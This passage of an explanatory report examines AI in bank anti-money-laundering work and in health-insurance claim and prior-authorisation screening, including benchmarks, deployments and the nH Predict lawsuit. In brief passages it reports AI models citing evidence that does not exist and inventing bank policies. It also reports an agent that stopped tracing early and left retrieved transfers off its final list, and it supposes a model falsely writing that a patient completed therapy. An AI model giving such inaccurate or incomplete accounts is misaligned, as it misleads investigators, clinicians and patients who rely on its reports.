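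FIS planned to make the agent generally available to its clients in the second half of 2026. In October, it launched an Anthropic-built "AML Investigations Agent" for all US banks, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026). This appears to be the same agent under a new name. If so, FIS met its schedule and also opened the product to banks that don't use its other systems.

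First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) has been using agents longer. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, according to the bank, they halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, from the supplier Nasdaq Verafin, describes one agent for sanctions alerts and another for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on high-risk customers. It reports a 50% reduction in time for only these two tasks, which overlap with money-laundering investigations but aren't the same work.

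Nasdaq Verafin doesn't state who makes the final decision at FNBO. Vocolife's *FNBO Deploys Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, an AI-generated summary of an article in The Banker, says the tools write explanations and highlight issues for human investigators. That suggests the investigators decide, but an AI-generated summary is weak evidence.

The first two of HKMA's four Hong Kong case studies mostly concern scoring models. In the first, an unnamed global bank worked with a cloud provider to develop Dynamic Risk Assessment, which scores customers' risk from their transactions, profiles and any past suspicious activity. The description fits HSBC, which developed a system of that name with Google Cloud. After a pilot in about 2021–2022 and a formal launch in 2023, the bank reported that false positives fell by 60%, that it detected two to four times more suspicious activity, and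 that investigations took about half as long. Analysts review the cases the system selects.

To see what those figures could mean, suppose that the old system raised 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 were truly suspicious.

| | Old system | New system, twice the detection | New system, four times the detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| False alerts | 9,500 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
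| Total | 10,000 | 4,800 | 5,800 |
| Precision | 5% | 21% | 34% |

Analysts would have about half as many alerts to review and would find far more suspicious activity in them. If the new system finds four times as much suspicious activity as the old rules, the old rules were finding at most a quarter of the total. Nobody knows how much the new system still misses, and the bank reported these figures without describing how it measured them.

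HKMA's second case study describes a regional bank that added two scoring models to its existing monitoring. One ranks alerts, and the other combines a customer's behaviour and connections into a risk score from 0 to 1. The bank wanted to catch more bad customers, not just to save labour, so the score doesn't replace its periodic customer reviews. An agent that writes investigation reports was still a proof of concept in June 2026. HKMA gives no performance figures for this bank and doesn't say who decides individual cases, although it describes retraining staff as analysts and investigators.

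### When software closes the alert

Automatically closing alerts would save more labour than drafting. In slides about AI for money-laundering compliance, Drozd (2024) lists a model that automatically closes alerts from a rule-based system. The slides list reduced investigation work as an advantage and explainability as a drawback, but they name no bank that uses the design. None of the deployments above is publicly described as using it either, so there are no published conditions for automatic closure to compare.

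A cautious bank might let software close only alerts with a simple, well-documented cause. For example, a company's payroll might trigger the same alert every month, with the same amount going to the same employees. The software could close these alerts unless the amount, the recipients or the company's ownership changed, and staff could check a sample. The nail salon's alert wouldn't qualify, because someone has to judge whether the salon's explanation is credible.

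US guidance on models gives banks little help in setting such conditions because it excludes agentic AI, as Pape (2026) points out in *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions*. FIS says emerging US regulation is pushing banks to move resources towards the highest-risk threats, which gives them a reason to spend less time on alerts that look harmless.

A bank can also reduce human review without closing any alerts, by raising fewer of them. When the global bank in Hong Kong replaced its rules with a scoring model, many transactions that would once have raised an alert no longer did, so people stopped reviewing them, just as if software had closed the alerts. The main difference is that an automatically closed alert leaves an entry that an auditor can examine later, while a transaction that scores below the threshold may leave only its score. A bank that says people decide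 every alert may therefore have delegated more to software than a bank that openly closes some alerts automatically.

### How many suspicious alerts does a triage system miss?

Torres and colleagues tested their system mainly on a public dataset of 20,000 artificial alerts and more than 16 million transactions. The dataset's creators fitted a statistical model to confidential records from the Danish bank Spar Nord and used it to generate data with similar properties. Torres and colleagues also used AMLSim, a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns among artificial payments.

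They sorted alerts by date where possible, using the earliest 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the latest 20% for testing. This is closer to a bank's situation than a random split, because the system has to judge alerts that came later than the ones it learned from. The correct answer was to escalate suspicious alerts and dismiss clearly normal ones, while borderline alerts could go to monitoring.

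The results include two summary measures. F1 combines precision, here the share of escalated alerts that are suspicious, with recall, the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The full system has a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.62.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. A bank that escalated only the few highest-scoring alerts would probably get high precision and low recall. Escalating more alerts would catch more of the suspicious ones but also bring more false alarms. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of alerts that are suspicious. The full system scored 0.75, which matches its recall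 only by coincidence.

The paper's precision and recall figures are easier to compare when converted into the results for every 100 suspicious alerts:

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Suspicious alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 22 | 355 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees | 66 | 34 | 91 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Model of the transaction network | 71 | 29 | 83 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
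| Language model alone | 60 | 40 | 134 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 27 | 76 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Full system, with counterfactual checks | 75 | 25 | 67 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The full system has the best F1 and PR-AUC, but the simple rules miss the fewest suspicious alerts. For every 100 suspicious alerts, replacing the rules with the full system would miss three more and spare investigators 288 harmless ones. If each escalated alert takes three hours, the bank saves 864 hours. That may well be a good trade if investigators use the time to find other crimes, and a poor one if the bank simply cuts staff. F1 doesn't account for the harm from a missed case or the value of an hour of work, so it can't be used to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

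A bank could also lower the system's threshold until it caught as many suspicious alerts as the rules do, 78, and then compare the workloads. Torres and colleagues describe a measure of workload at a fixed recall but don't publish the result. That result would be more useful to a bank than either summary score.

Some of the 25 missed alerts may have gone to monitoring instead of being dismissed, which would give the bank another chance to notice them. But recall covers only transactions that had already raised an alert. A launderer who avoided every scenario wouldn't be among the 100, so the bank's true rate of missed laundering is higher than 25% by an unknown amount.

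### Can an investigator trust the explanation?

The largest improvement came from giving the language model evidence to cite. On its own, the model often cited evidence that didn't exist, and only 62% of its citations were valid. With retrieved evidence, 96% were valid, and with the full system, 98% were. The rate of errors in amounts, dates and similar details fell from 11% to 3%, and the rate of invented or misquoted bank policies from 14% to 2%.

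A valid citation can still fail to support the sentence it follows. In the full system, the cited evidence contained the relevant names and figures for 88% of sentences. At that rate, an explanation of 25 sentences would have about three whose cited evidence lacked some of those details. An investigator would need to check the sources to find them, which would use up some of the time the system saves.

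Torres and colleagues also tested whether the cited evidence had influenced the recommendation. A model could recommend escalation because of the customer's country but cite the cash deposits instead. In their counterfactual checks, they change a fact in the file and run the case again. In the salon's case, they might remove the repeated deposits to see whether the system still makes the same recommendation, or remove a key document to see whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasoning.

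The full system responded properly to the removal of evidence 76% of the time, compared with 57% without the checks. For 58% of alerts, up from 41%, it also found a small, plausible change that would alter the outcome. Such a change can show an investigator which document to request, for example when proof of the second shop would turn an escalation into a dismissal. However, a rules engine or a simple scoring model determines whether a change counts as valid, so the 58% partly measures agreement between two pieces of software.

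The researchers wrote the policy documents themselves and produced the case summaries from structured data, so the test material was tidy, whereas a real file may contain contradictory notes by several employees. They don't name the language models they used. The test supports having a language model work from cited evidence, but a bank can't assume it would get the same recall on its own alerts. Torres and colleagues recommend running such a system on a bank's past alerts before it affects any live ones.

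### Following stolen cryptocurrency

*AMLBench*, the benchmark of real laundering incidents on blockchains, covers 24 cases from 2018 to 2025 and about 5.05 million transfers on or around the accounts involved. The agent starts each case with between 1 and 93 known transfers and has to find the other transfers that moved the money. It can look up an account's activity, inspect a transaction, search for transfers, and request suggestions about where funds were split, combined or exchanged for another currency. The researchers compare its final list with transfers that earlier studies labelled as laundering.

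OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra investigated each case once, with a limit of 50 rounds of queries. On average, 81% of the transfers it listed were relevant (precision), and it found 60% of the relevant transfers (recall). Results varied widely between cases.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers on the agent's list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 98% | 98% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
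| ATO | 51 | 333 | 15% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 17% | 0.5% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100% | 2% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |

The average recall of 60% weights every case equally, whether it has 20 relevant transfers or 431,719. Across all 24 cases, the agent found about 12,000 of 691,539 relevant transfers, or less than 2%. Without the three largest cases, it found 62%. The agent is therefore fairly capable on small and medium-sized incidents but falls far short of a complete investigation on large ones.

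In the three largest cases, the agent retrieved less than 2.5% of the relevant transfers before it stopped. The limit of 50 rounds may have contributed in PlusToken and Bybit, where it used 46 and 48 rounds, but it stopped after 34 in Upbit. Its instructions had told it to continue as long as the evidence supported further tracing. It also found less than 3% of the relevant accounts in these cases, which matters because an investigator may need only to know which accounts received the money, rather than have a complete list of transfers.

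Other cases failed in different ways. In ATO, the agent found every relevant transfer but also included 282 that the earlier studies hadn't labelled as relevant. In BadgerDAO, its searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but its final list included only the one it had started with, so an investigator who read only that list would have learned nothing new.

Some omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, 192 of which had an amount of zero. In Vulcan Forged, it excluded some payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the connection. The labels come from public reports and earlier tracing studies and may be incomplete, so some of the extra transfers in ATO might have been relevant.

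The researchers also ran four OpenAI models three times each on Bybit, the case with the most records. Each model's precision averaged between 87% and 95%, but none retrieved more than about 2% of the relevant transfers. GPT-6 Astra's final list included 52% of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while the three older GPT-5.6 models included less than 5% of theirs. Astra was no better at finding relevant transfers, however, since one of the older models retrieved slightly more of them.

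The AMLBench scores don't predict how well an agent would handle the nail salon. The thefts in AMLBench are known crimes, and anyone can see the transfers on the blockchain. A bank investigator must first decide whether anything criminal has happened. The bank knows more about its customers, but it usually can't see what happens after money moves to another bank. The pattern of errors is still relevant. An investigator who checked every transfer on the Bybit list would find that 94% were correct, and could easily conclude that the agent had done well. The investigator would have to search beyond the list to discover that the agent had missed 99% of the relevant transfers.

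### What time savings leave out

FIS plans to evaluate its agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work and review time. It also promises better investigations and fewer false positives, but its list of measures doesn't include missed crime. The three measures could all improve even if the agent missed more crime. If it failed to retrieve a suspicious account, for example, the investigator would have less to read and could close the case sooner.

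Suppliers sometimes claim fewer misses. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* (2026) reports "50% higher analyst accuracy with fewer false positives and negatives" for a fraud tool at the Omaha bank. If this means the share of correct decisions rose by half, analysts were previously right at most two-thirds of the time, since the new share can't exceed 100%, but Pindrop may define accuracy differently. Pindrop also reports that investigations became 35–40% faster, saving an average of 11 to 13 minutes per case, which implies that a case previously took a little over half an hour.

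Faster review can help a bank find more crime even if analysts miss more of the suspicious alerts they review, provided the bank previously left some alerts unreviewed. Suppose that analysts working alone catch 90 of every 100 suspicious alerts they review. With an agent, they can review twice as many alerts but catch only 80 of every 100 suspicious ones, because they sometimes accept an incomplete write-up. For every 100 suspicious alerts, a bank that already reviewed all its alerts would save time but miss ten more cases, while a bank that had the staff to review only half would catch 80 instead of 45.

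To tell which situation it is in, a bank needs to know how many suspicious alerts its staff catch with and without the agent. It could give the same past alerts to two groups of investigators, only one of which uses the agent, and have a third group review them all thoroughly. FIS, Nasdaq Verafin and Pindrop could strengthen their claims with such a test, particularly if it included cases where the agent had missed something important.

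### The transactions TD Bank didn't monitor

An agent that investigates alerts depends on the software that raises them, and that software can leave most transactions unexamined. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 after such a failure. According to the US Justice Department, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024.

No model scored these transactions because the bank had deliberately left whole categories out of its automated monitoring, including domestic automated clearing house transfers and most cheques. It also made no substantial changes to its monitoring from 2014 to 2022, although its business grew and its own staff and auditors reported problems. Executives kept to what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", a budget policy that spending shouldn't rise from one year to the next.

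Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, and five employees helped another network. Some of the activity was obvious to honest staff. After a customer bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in one day, an employee asked how that wasn't money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is".

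A better investigation agent would have done little about the 92%, because those transactions couldn't trigger an automated alert. It might even have made the programme look more effective, by helping staff clear alerts from the remaining 8% quickly and with well-written explanations. Employees could still refer suspicious customers themselves, but that depends on them noticing the activity and on someone acting on the referral.

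After holding down its spending on monitoring, TD Bank became the largest bank in US history to plead guilty to failures in its programme under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in total, including more than $1.8 billion to the Justice Department and penalties from its regulators. The OCC also capped the assets of its US retail banks, which limited its ability to expand.

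## How do health insurers screen claims and treatment requests?

Health insurers screen claims, which are bills for care already provided, and prior authorisation requests, which are made before the care. In Medicare's fraud screening, software mainly picks out suspicious providers for people to investigate. Many private insurers use AI to approve treatment requests, or are considering it, and say that clinicians make the refusals. This arrangement prevents software from refusing requests on its own, but it also means that clinicians mostly see requests the software would not approve and may assume something is wrong with them.

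### Fraud, medical necessity and coding

Suppose a laboratory bills an insurer $2,000 for a genetic test. If the laboratory knowingly billed for a test it never did, the claim is fraudulent. If it did the test but the result could not have affected the patient's treatment, the test was not medically necessary. If the patient needed the test but the laboratory used the billing code for a larger one, the claim has the wrong code. The insurer can object in all three cases, but it needs different evidence for each.

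| Judgment | Main data | Automated step | If nobody intervenes | Human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Billing patterns across many claims | Flag unusual providers | The insurer pays | Investigate the provider |
| Medical necessity | Medical records and coverage criteria | Approve requests that clearly meet the criteria | The patient waits | Decide the remaining requests |
| Coding | Codes on the bill, sometimes the records | Reject the bill or lower a code | The provider gets less or nothing | Review the records if the provider objects |

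The categories can overlap. A laboratory that uses the wrong code once has probably made a mistake, but one that deliberately uses it in thousands of claims is committing fraud. The difference is rarely clear from a single bill, which is one reason fraud software looks for patterns.

### How Medicare looks for fraud

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, pays more than a billion claims a year to over 1.4 million providers. GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how Medicare screens these claims. Automated checks called edits first deny claims that break payment rules, such as those that lack information or include two services that a provider may not bill together. Clinicians and coding specialists read the medical records for less than 1% of claims.

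A separate Fraud Prevention System gives risk scores to providers. Its models look for sudden jumps in billing, providers who bill very differently from others in their specialty, and patients who live implausibly far away. A simple rule can flag a provider who claims for more than 24 hours of care in a day. Contractors in five regions combine these leads with others from complaints, tips and their own models, and decide which to pursue. Their investigators interview patients, visit offices and read records. They can refer a case to law enforcement. They can also recommend that CMS review all of the provider's claims before paying, suspend payments, or revoke the provider's right to bill Medicare.

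CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim solely because of data analytics. In an August announcement, CMS (2026) said it can use analytics to flag claims automatically and, "when appropriate, hold, reject, or deny" them before payment. Both statements can be true if CMS finds another reason to deny a claim after flagging it, such as missing records. CMS didn't say how often a person reviews a flagged claim before the agency denies it.

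Speed matters because some fraudsters submit a huge number of claims within weeks and disappear with the money. In 2023 and 2024, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion of urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS says it stopped over 99% of the payments by suspending the suppliers. Fraudsters also adapt when their claims are denied. A Texas laboratory that began billing at the end of February 2026 changed its billing pattern in early April, after CMS denied $1.2 million of its claims. Analysts were still monitoring the laboratory, and CMS suspended its payments and revoked its billing rights that month.

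CMS investigated 7,701 providers and imposed 537 payment suspensions in 2025, according to its annual report, *Crushing Fraud*. At the end of the year it was withholding $5.7 billion. It suspended another $539 million between January and late August 2026. The Fraud Defense Operations Center, a team of analysts, investigators, lawyers and law enforcement officers, suspended $371 million of this, from 267 providers. That is about $1.4 million per provider, compared with over $7 million in 2025, when the centre suspended 249 providers. CMS may be catching schemes before they grow, or it may have moved on to smaller businesses.

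The savings estimates are less reliable. GAO reports that CMS prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Nearly nine-tenths of this is CMS's projection of what it would have paid providers it suspended or removed from the programme. CMS claims to have saved $42 billion in fiscal year 2025 alone, but its announcement does not explain how it counted the savings. Neither figure can be used to calculate what share of fraud CMS stops, because, as GAO notes, there is no reliable estimate of total Medicare fraud.

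### What a suspension does to an honest provider

CMS can suspend a provider's Medicare payments over a "credible allegation of fraud", which falls well short of proof, and it doesn't have to warn the provider first. The provider can send a written rebuttal but can't formally appeal the suspension, which may last six months or much longer.

Suppose an honest wheelchair supplier takes in $100,000 a month, including $70,000 from Medicare, and spends $90,000 on wages, rent and stock. If CMS suspends all its Medicare payments, the supplier falls $60,000 short each month, so savings of $150,000 would last two and a half months. By the time CMS clears the supplier after six months and pays everything it owes, the business may already have closed, forcing its patients to find another supplier.

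CMS's published results don't show how often this happens. Of the 249 providers that the Fraud Defense Operations Center suspended in 2025, CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127. Some of the other 122 may still have been under investigation, and others may have been honest. If every revocation was justified, between 51% and 100% of the suspensions were correct. CMS could narrow this range by publishing how many suspensions it lifted after finding no wrongdoing.

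### How many private insurers use AI?

The most detailed figures come from a survey of 93 health insurers by commissioners in 16 US states. NAIC (2025), the commissioners' national association, reported that 84% of the insurers used AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) uses the survey to brief state legislators. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) breaks the answers down by task. The table covers the 76 insurers that sell major medical plans to individuals.

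| Task | Insurers using, planning or exploring AI | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving prior authorisation requests | 52 | 68% |
| Denying prior authorisation requests | 9 | 12% |
| Deciding whether a treatment needs prior authorisation | 26 | 34% |
| Detecting fraud by medical providers | 39 | 51% |
| Checking codes on outpatient medical claims | 27 | 36% |
| Deciding whether a patient is eligible for a benefit | 20 | 26% |

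These shares overstate actual use because they include insurers that were only planning or exploring it. Humphreys reports that 29% of models for prior authorisation were in production, the lowest share of ten areas, compared with 70% for fraud detection. The survey also counted ordinary regression models as AI, so its figures are weak evidence of how much insurers use language models or agents. It didn't cover Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, in which insurers make millions of prior authorisation decisions a year.

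Of the 84 insurers that answered, 59 said they audited their models and 25 said they didn't.

### When software approves and people deny

Fifty-two insurers were interested in AI for approvals and only nine in AI for denials, which fits the industry's promise that clinicians make the denials. According to Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization*, all the health plans that answered an industry survey agreed that they don't use AI to deny requests on medical grounds without a clinician's review. The nine insurers may have been thinking of software that recommends a denial for a clinician to confirm.

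Suppose an insurer covers a knee scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The software approves the scan when it finds the physiotherapy in the patient's notes. But if the only evidence is a blurry copy of a letter, the software may miss it and pass the request to a clinician with a label such as "criterion not met". The clinician then starts with a file marked as doubtful, even though the patient qualifies for the scan.

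The design can still protect patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests meet the criteria, and clinicians who review every request wrongly deny 5% of the valid ones, or 45 patients. If software instead approves 720 valid requests and passes the rest to clinicians, they review 180 valid requests and 100 invalid ones. Even if the label makes clinicians three times as likely to deny a valid request, they wrongly deny 15% of the 180, or 27 patients, because the software has already approved the other 720. Patients as a group would be worse off than without the software only if clinicians wrongly denied more than 25% of the valid requests they saw.

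However, the 180 patients whose valid requests the software didn't approve are worse off. Without the label, clinicians would have wrongly denied nine of them instead of 27. These patients are likely to have unusual conditions or incomplete records, or to attend small clinics that still send faxes.

The result also depends on how many valid requests the software approves. If it approved only 300, the clinicians would see the other 600 and wrongly deny 90, twice as many as without the software. A clinician would have reviewed every denial in either case, so a regulator can't use the insurers' promise to tell a system that cuts wrongful denials by 40% from one that doubles them. The regulator would need to know how often the software approves valid requests and how often clinicians wrongly deny the rest.

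Insurers plan to rely on this design much more, with a 2027 target of making 80% of approvals in real time, up from about 20%, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). In an American Medical Association survey that Undark cites, 61% of doctors worried that AI would increase denials of care they consider necessary, though the survey doesn't show whether AI has that effect.

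### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a November 2023 lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth.

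The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain, and what help they will need afterwards. It is a scoring model, not an AI agent. The dispute is about how naviHealth's staff use its estimates.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end payment for nursing care. It alleges that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. It also alleges that patients rarely stayed more than 14 days before denials began, and that employees refused to show patients the tool's reports, saying the information was proprietary. Much of this comes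 from investigations by the news outlet STAT.

A 1% target would leave little room for judgment. If an employee had 100 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, 1% of the total would be 20 days. A single patient who needed 40 days instead of 20 would use up the whole allowance, unless others left early.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool this way. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, may approve care but not deny it. When they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors called medical directors. Only these doctors can deny care, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum made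 the same point in Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, calling the tool a guide to the help a patient may need.

However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs nursing care. If the tool predicts 17 days, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 15, whereas a prediction of slower recovery would have led to a review on day 25. The prediction can therefore influence when a doctor makes the decision, even if the doctor never sees it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment, but a coordinator under pressure to meet the 1% target would have a reason to follow the prediction and refer more patients to the doctors.

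*Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites a Senate finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after nH Predict came into use. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth took over the reviews in the same period, so its staff and procedures could also have caused the increase.

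In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court won't decide whether each patient needed more care, so the plaintiffs could win without establishing how accurate nH Predict is.

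On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request for UnitedHealth's documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The two sides are now also fighting over damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they were promised. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that a court can't award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

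The case is still far from trial. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. In September, the court then extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, and Cigna is fighting a lawsuit over doctors who allegedly denied claims in batches.

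### Does a 90% reversal rate mean a 90% error rate?

The plaintiffs base their claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" on their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different market, the individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Even if both numbers were right, successful appeals would account for only 18 of every 10,000 denials, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,982 were wrong.

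Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Carroll (2025) cites a study by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorisation denials and won 81.7% of those appeals. Potter puts denials in 2023 at 3.2 million. Combining these figures gives about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals, with the other 2.8 million denials never appealed.

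Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every failed appeal was rightly denied, the error rate among all denials is

a·r + (1 − a)·u = 0.096 + 0.883·u.

The overall error rate would be 14% if 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, and 54% if half were. The appeal figures alone are consistent with any rate from about 10% to 98%.

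People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, since their doctors are willing to spend time on the appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have included a record with the appeal that was missing from the original request.

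A better method is to have independent clinicians review a random sample of all denials, appealed or not. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage denials and reported in 2022 that more than one in ten of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to Undark. That is far below 82%, but at 3.2 million denials a year it would still mean over 320,000 wrongful denials. This rate would measure insurers' decisions rather than the accuracy of nH Predict. Measuring the tool's accuracy would also require checking its predictions for patients whose care UnitedHealth didn't cut short.

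### When software lowers a billing code

US doctors bill office visits at different levels. For a returning patient, a level 4 visit requires moderately complex medical decisions or at least 30 minutes of the doctor's time, while a level 3 visit requires simpler decisions or at least 20 minutes. If a doctor bills level 4 for a sore throat, an insurer's software may downcode the claim, which means reducing the payment to the level 3 rate because the diagnosis doesn't appear to justify level 4.

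The software may be right, since some providers exaggerate, and CMS targets inflated codes as a type of laboratory fraud. But a claim contains little beyond codes. The medical notes could show that the patient with the sore throat was receiving chemotherapy and needed a much more careful examination. A person usually reads those notes only if the doctor's office disputes the payment.

The office often has little reason to dispute a lower payment. If the difference is $40, the office wins half of its disputes, and each takes $25 of staff time, it would lose an average of $5 per dispute. It would therefore accept the lower payment, even though half its complaints were justified. If the insurer reduced payment this way for 1,000 visits a year, the office would receive $40,000 less without any claim being denied. The insurers' promise to have a clinician review denials based on medical necessity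 doesn't cover these cases.

Humphreys counted 27 insurers that were using, planning or exploring AI to analyse codes on outpatient medical claims. That figure doesn't distinguish software that lowers codes automatically from software that flags claims for a person to review, so it can't be used to estimate how common automatic downcoding is.

### When hospitals write with AI as well

Hospitals and medical practices can use language-model agents to read a patient's records and the insurer's criteria, draft a request that addresses each criterion, and write an appeal if the insurer refuses. This could make it worthwhile to dispute a $40 reduction, because the cost of staff time might fall from $25 to a few dollars. It could also help patients whose requests fail only because someone left out a document. Nineteen insurers that sell individual plans told the commissioners that they intended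 to require doctors and hospitals in their networks to use systems with AI.

Easier appeals would put pressure on the people who decide them. If providers appealed half of Medicare Advantage's 3.2 million denials, insurers would receive 1.6 million appeals, more than four times as many as in 2023. They would need more reviewers, fewer denials or more automation. Jared Dashevsky, a physician quoted by Undark, sees an "arms race to deny faster and appeal faster". The reversal rate might also fall, because providers would appeal weaker cases. Insurers could then cite the lower rate as proof that their denials had improved, even if the denials had not changed.

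AI-written requests are also riskier when software approves them. A language model given the insurer's requirement of six weeks of physiotherapy may write that the patient completed it when the records mention only a referral. If a busy doctor signs the request and the insurer's software accepts it, nobody has compared that sentence with the records. The insurer can catch some of these errors by checking its payment data, since it would normally have received bills from the physiotherapist. GAO warns that criminals may also use the technology to generate false claims and the medical records to support them.

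## What happened when Medicare hired AI companies to review treatment requests?

Traditional Medicare used to pay for most treatments without approving them in advance. In January 2026, six technology companies began reviewing requests for 13 services in six states in a trial called WISeR. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays them a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse requests. By the end of March, CMS had written to four of the six about late decisions, missing letters, a portal that hadn't opened or questionable refusals. Most of the documented failures came from rushed software and paperwork. The published records don't show how often the companies refused treatment that Medicare should have covered.

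### Which treatments need approval?

The 13 services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery that fuses bones in the neck, cement injections for collapsed vertebrae (kyphoplasty), and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency chose services that already have public coverage criteria, can harm patients who don't need them, and may have a history of fraud or waste. CMS excluded emergency care.

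CMS's strongest reason to act was the rising cost of skin substitutes. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mainly because the average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. In 2024 they made up 83% of its spending on all WISeR services. Prior authorisation doesn't lower prices, but on the day WISeR began, CMS separately cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide, from an average of $1,470 per square centimetre to about $127. CMS expects the cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%.

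If that happens, the WISeR services will cost Medicare about $3 billion a year nationwide instead of $12.3 billion. About a fifth of the patients live in the six states, so the companies may review roughly $600 million of care a year. KFF concludes that the trial will likely have a modest impact in its first year.

That conclusion concerns the trial's scale, but the effect on an individual patient can still be large. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services in 2024. Nationwide, 86% of such patients had treatment for orthopaedic pain and 9% had skin substitutes. The reviews therefore mostly affect people seeking treatment for pain, although most of the money was spent on treating wounds.

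### Asking first or treating first

An Ohio surgeon who wants to implant a nerve stimulator can ask for approval before operating. The request goes to Innovaccer, the company that reviews requests in Ohio, directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. If Innovaccer refuses, the surgeon can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

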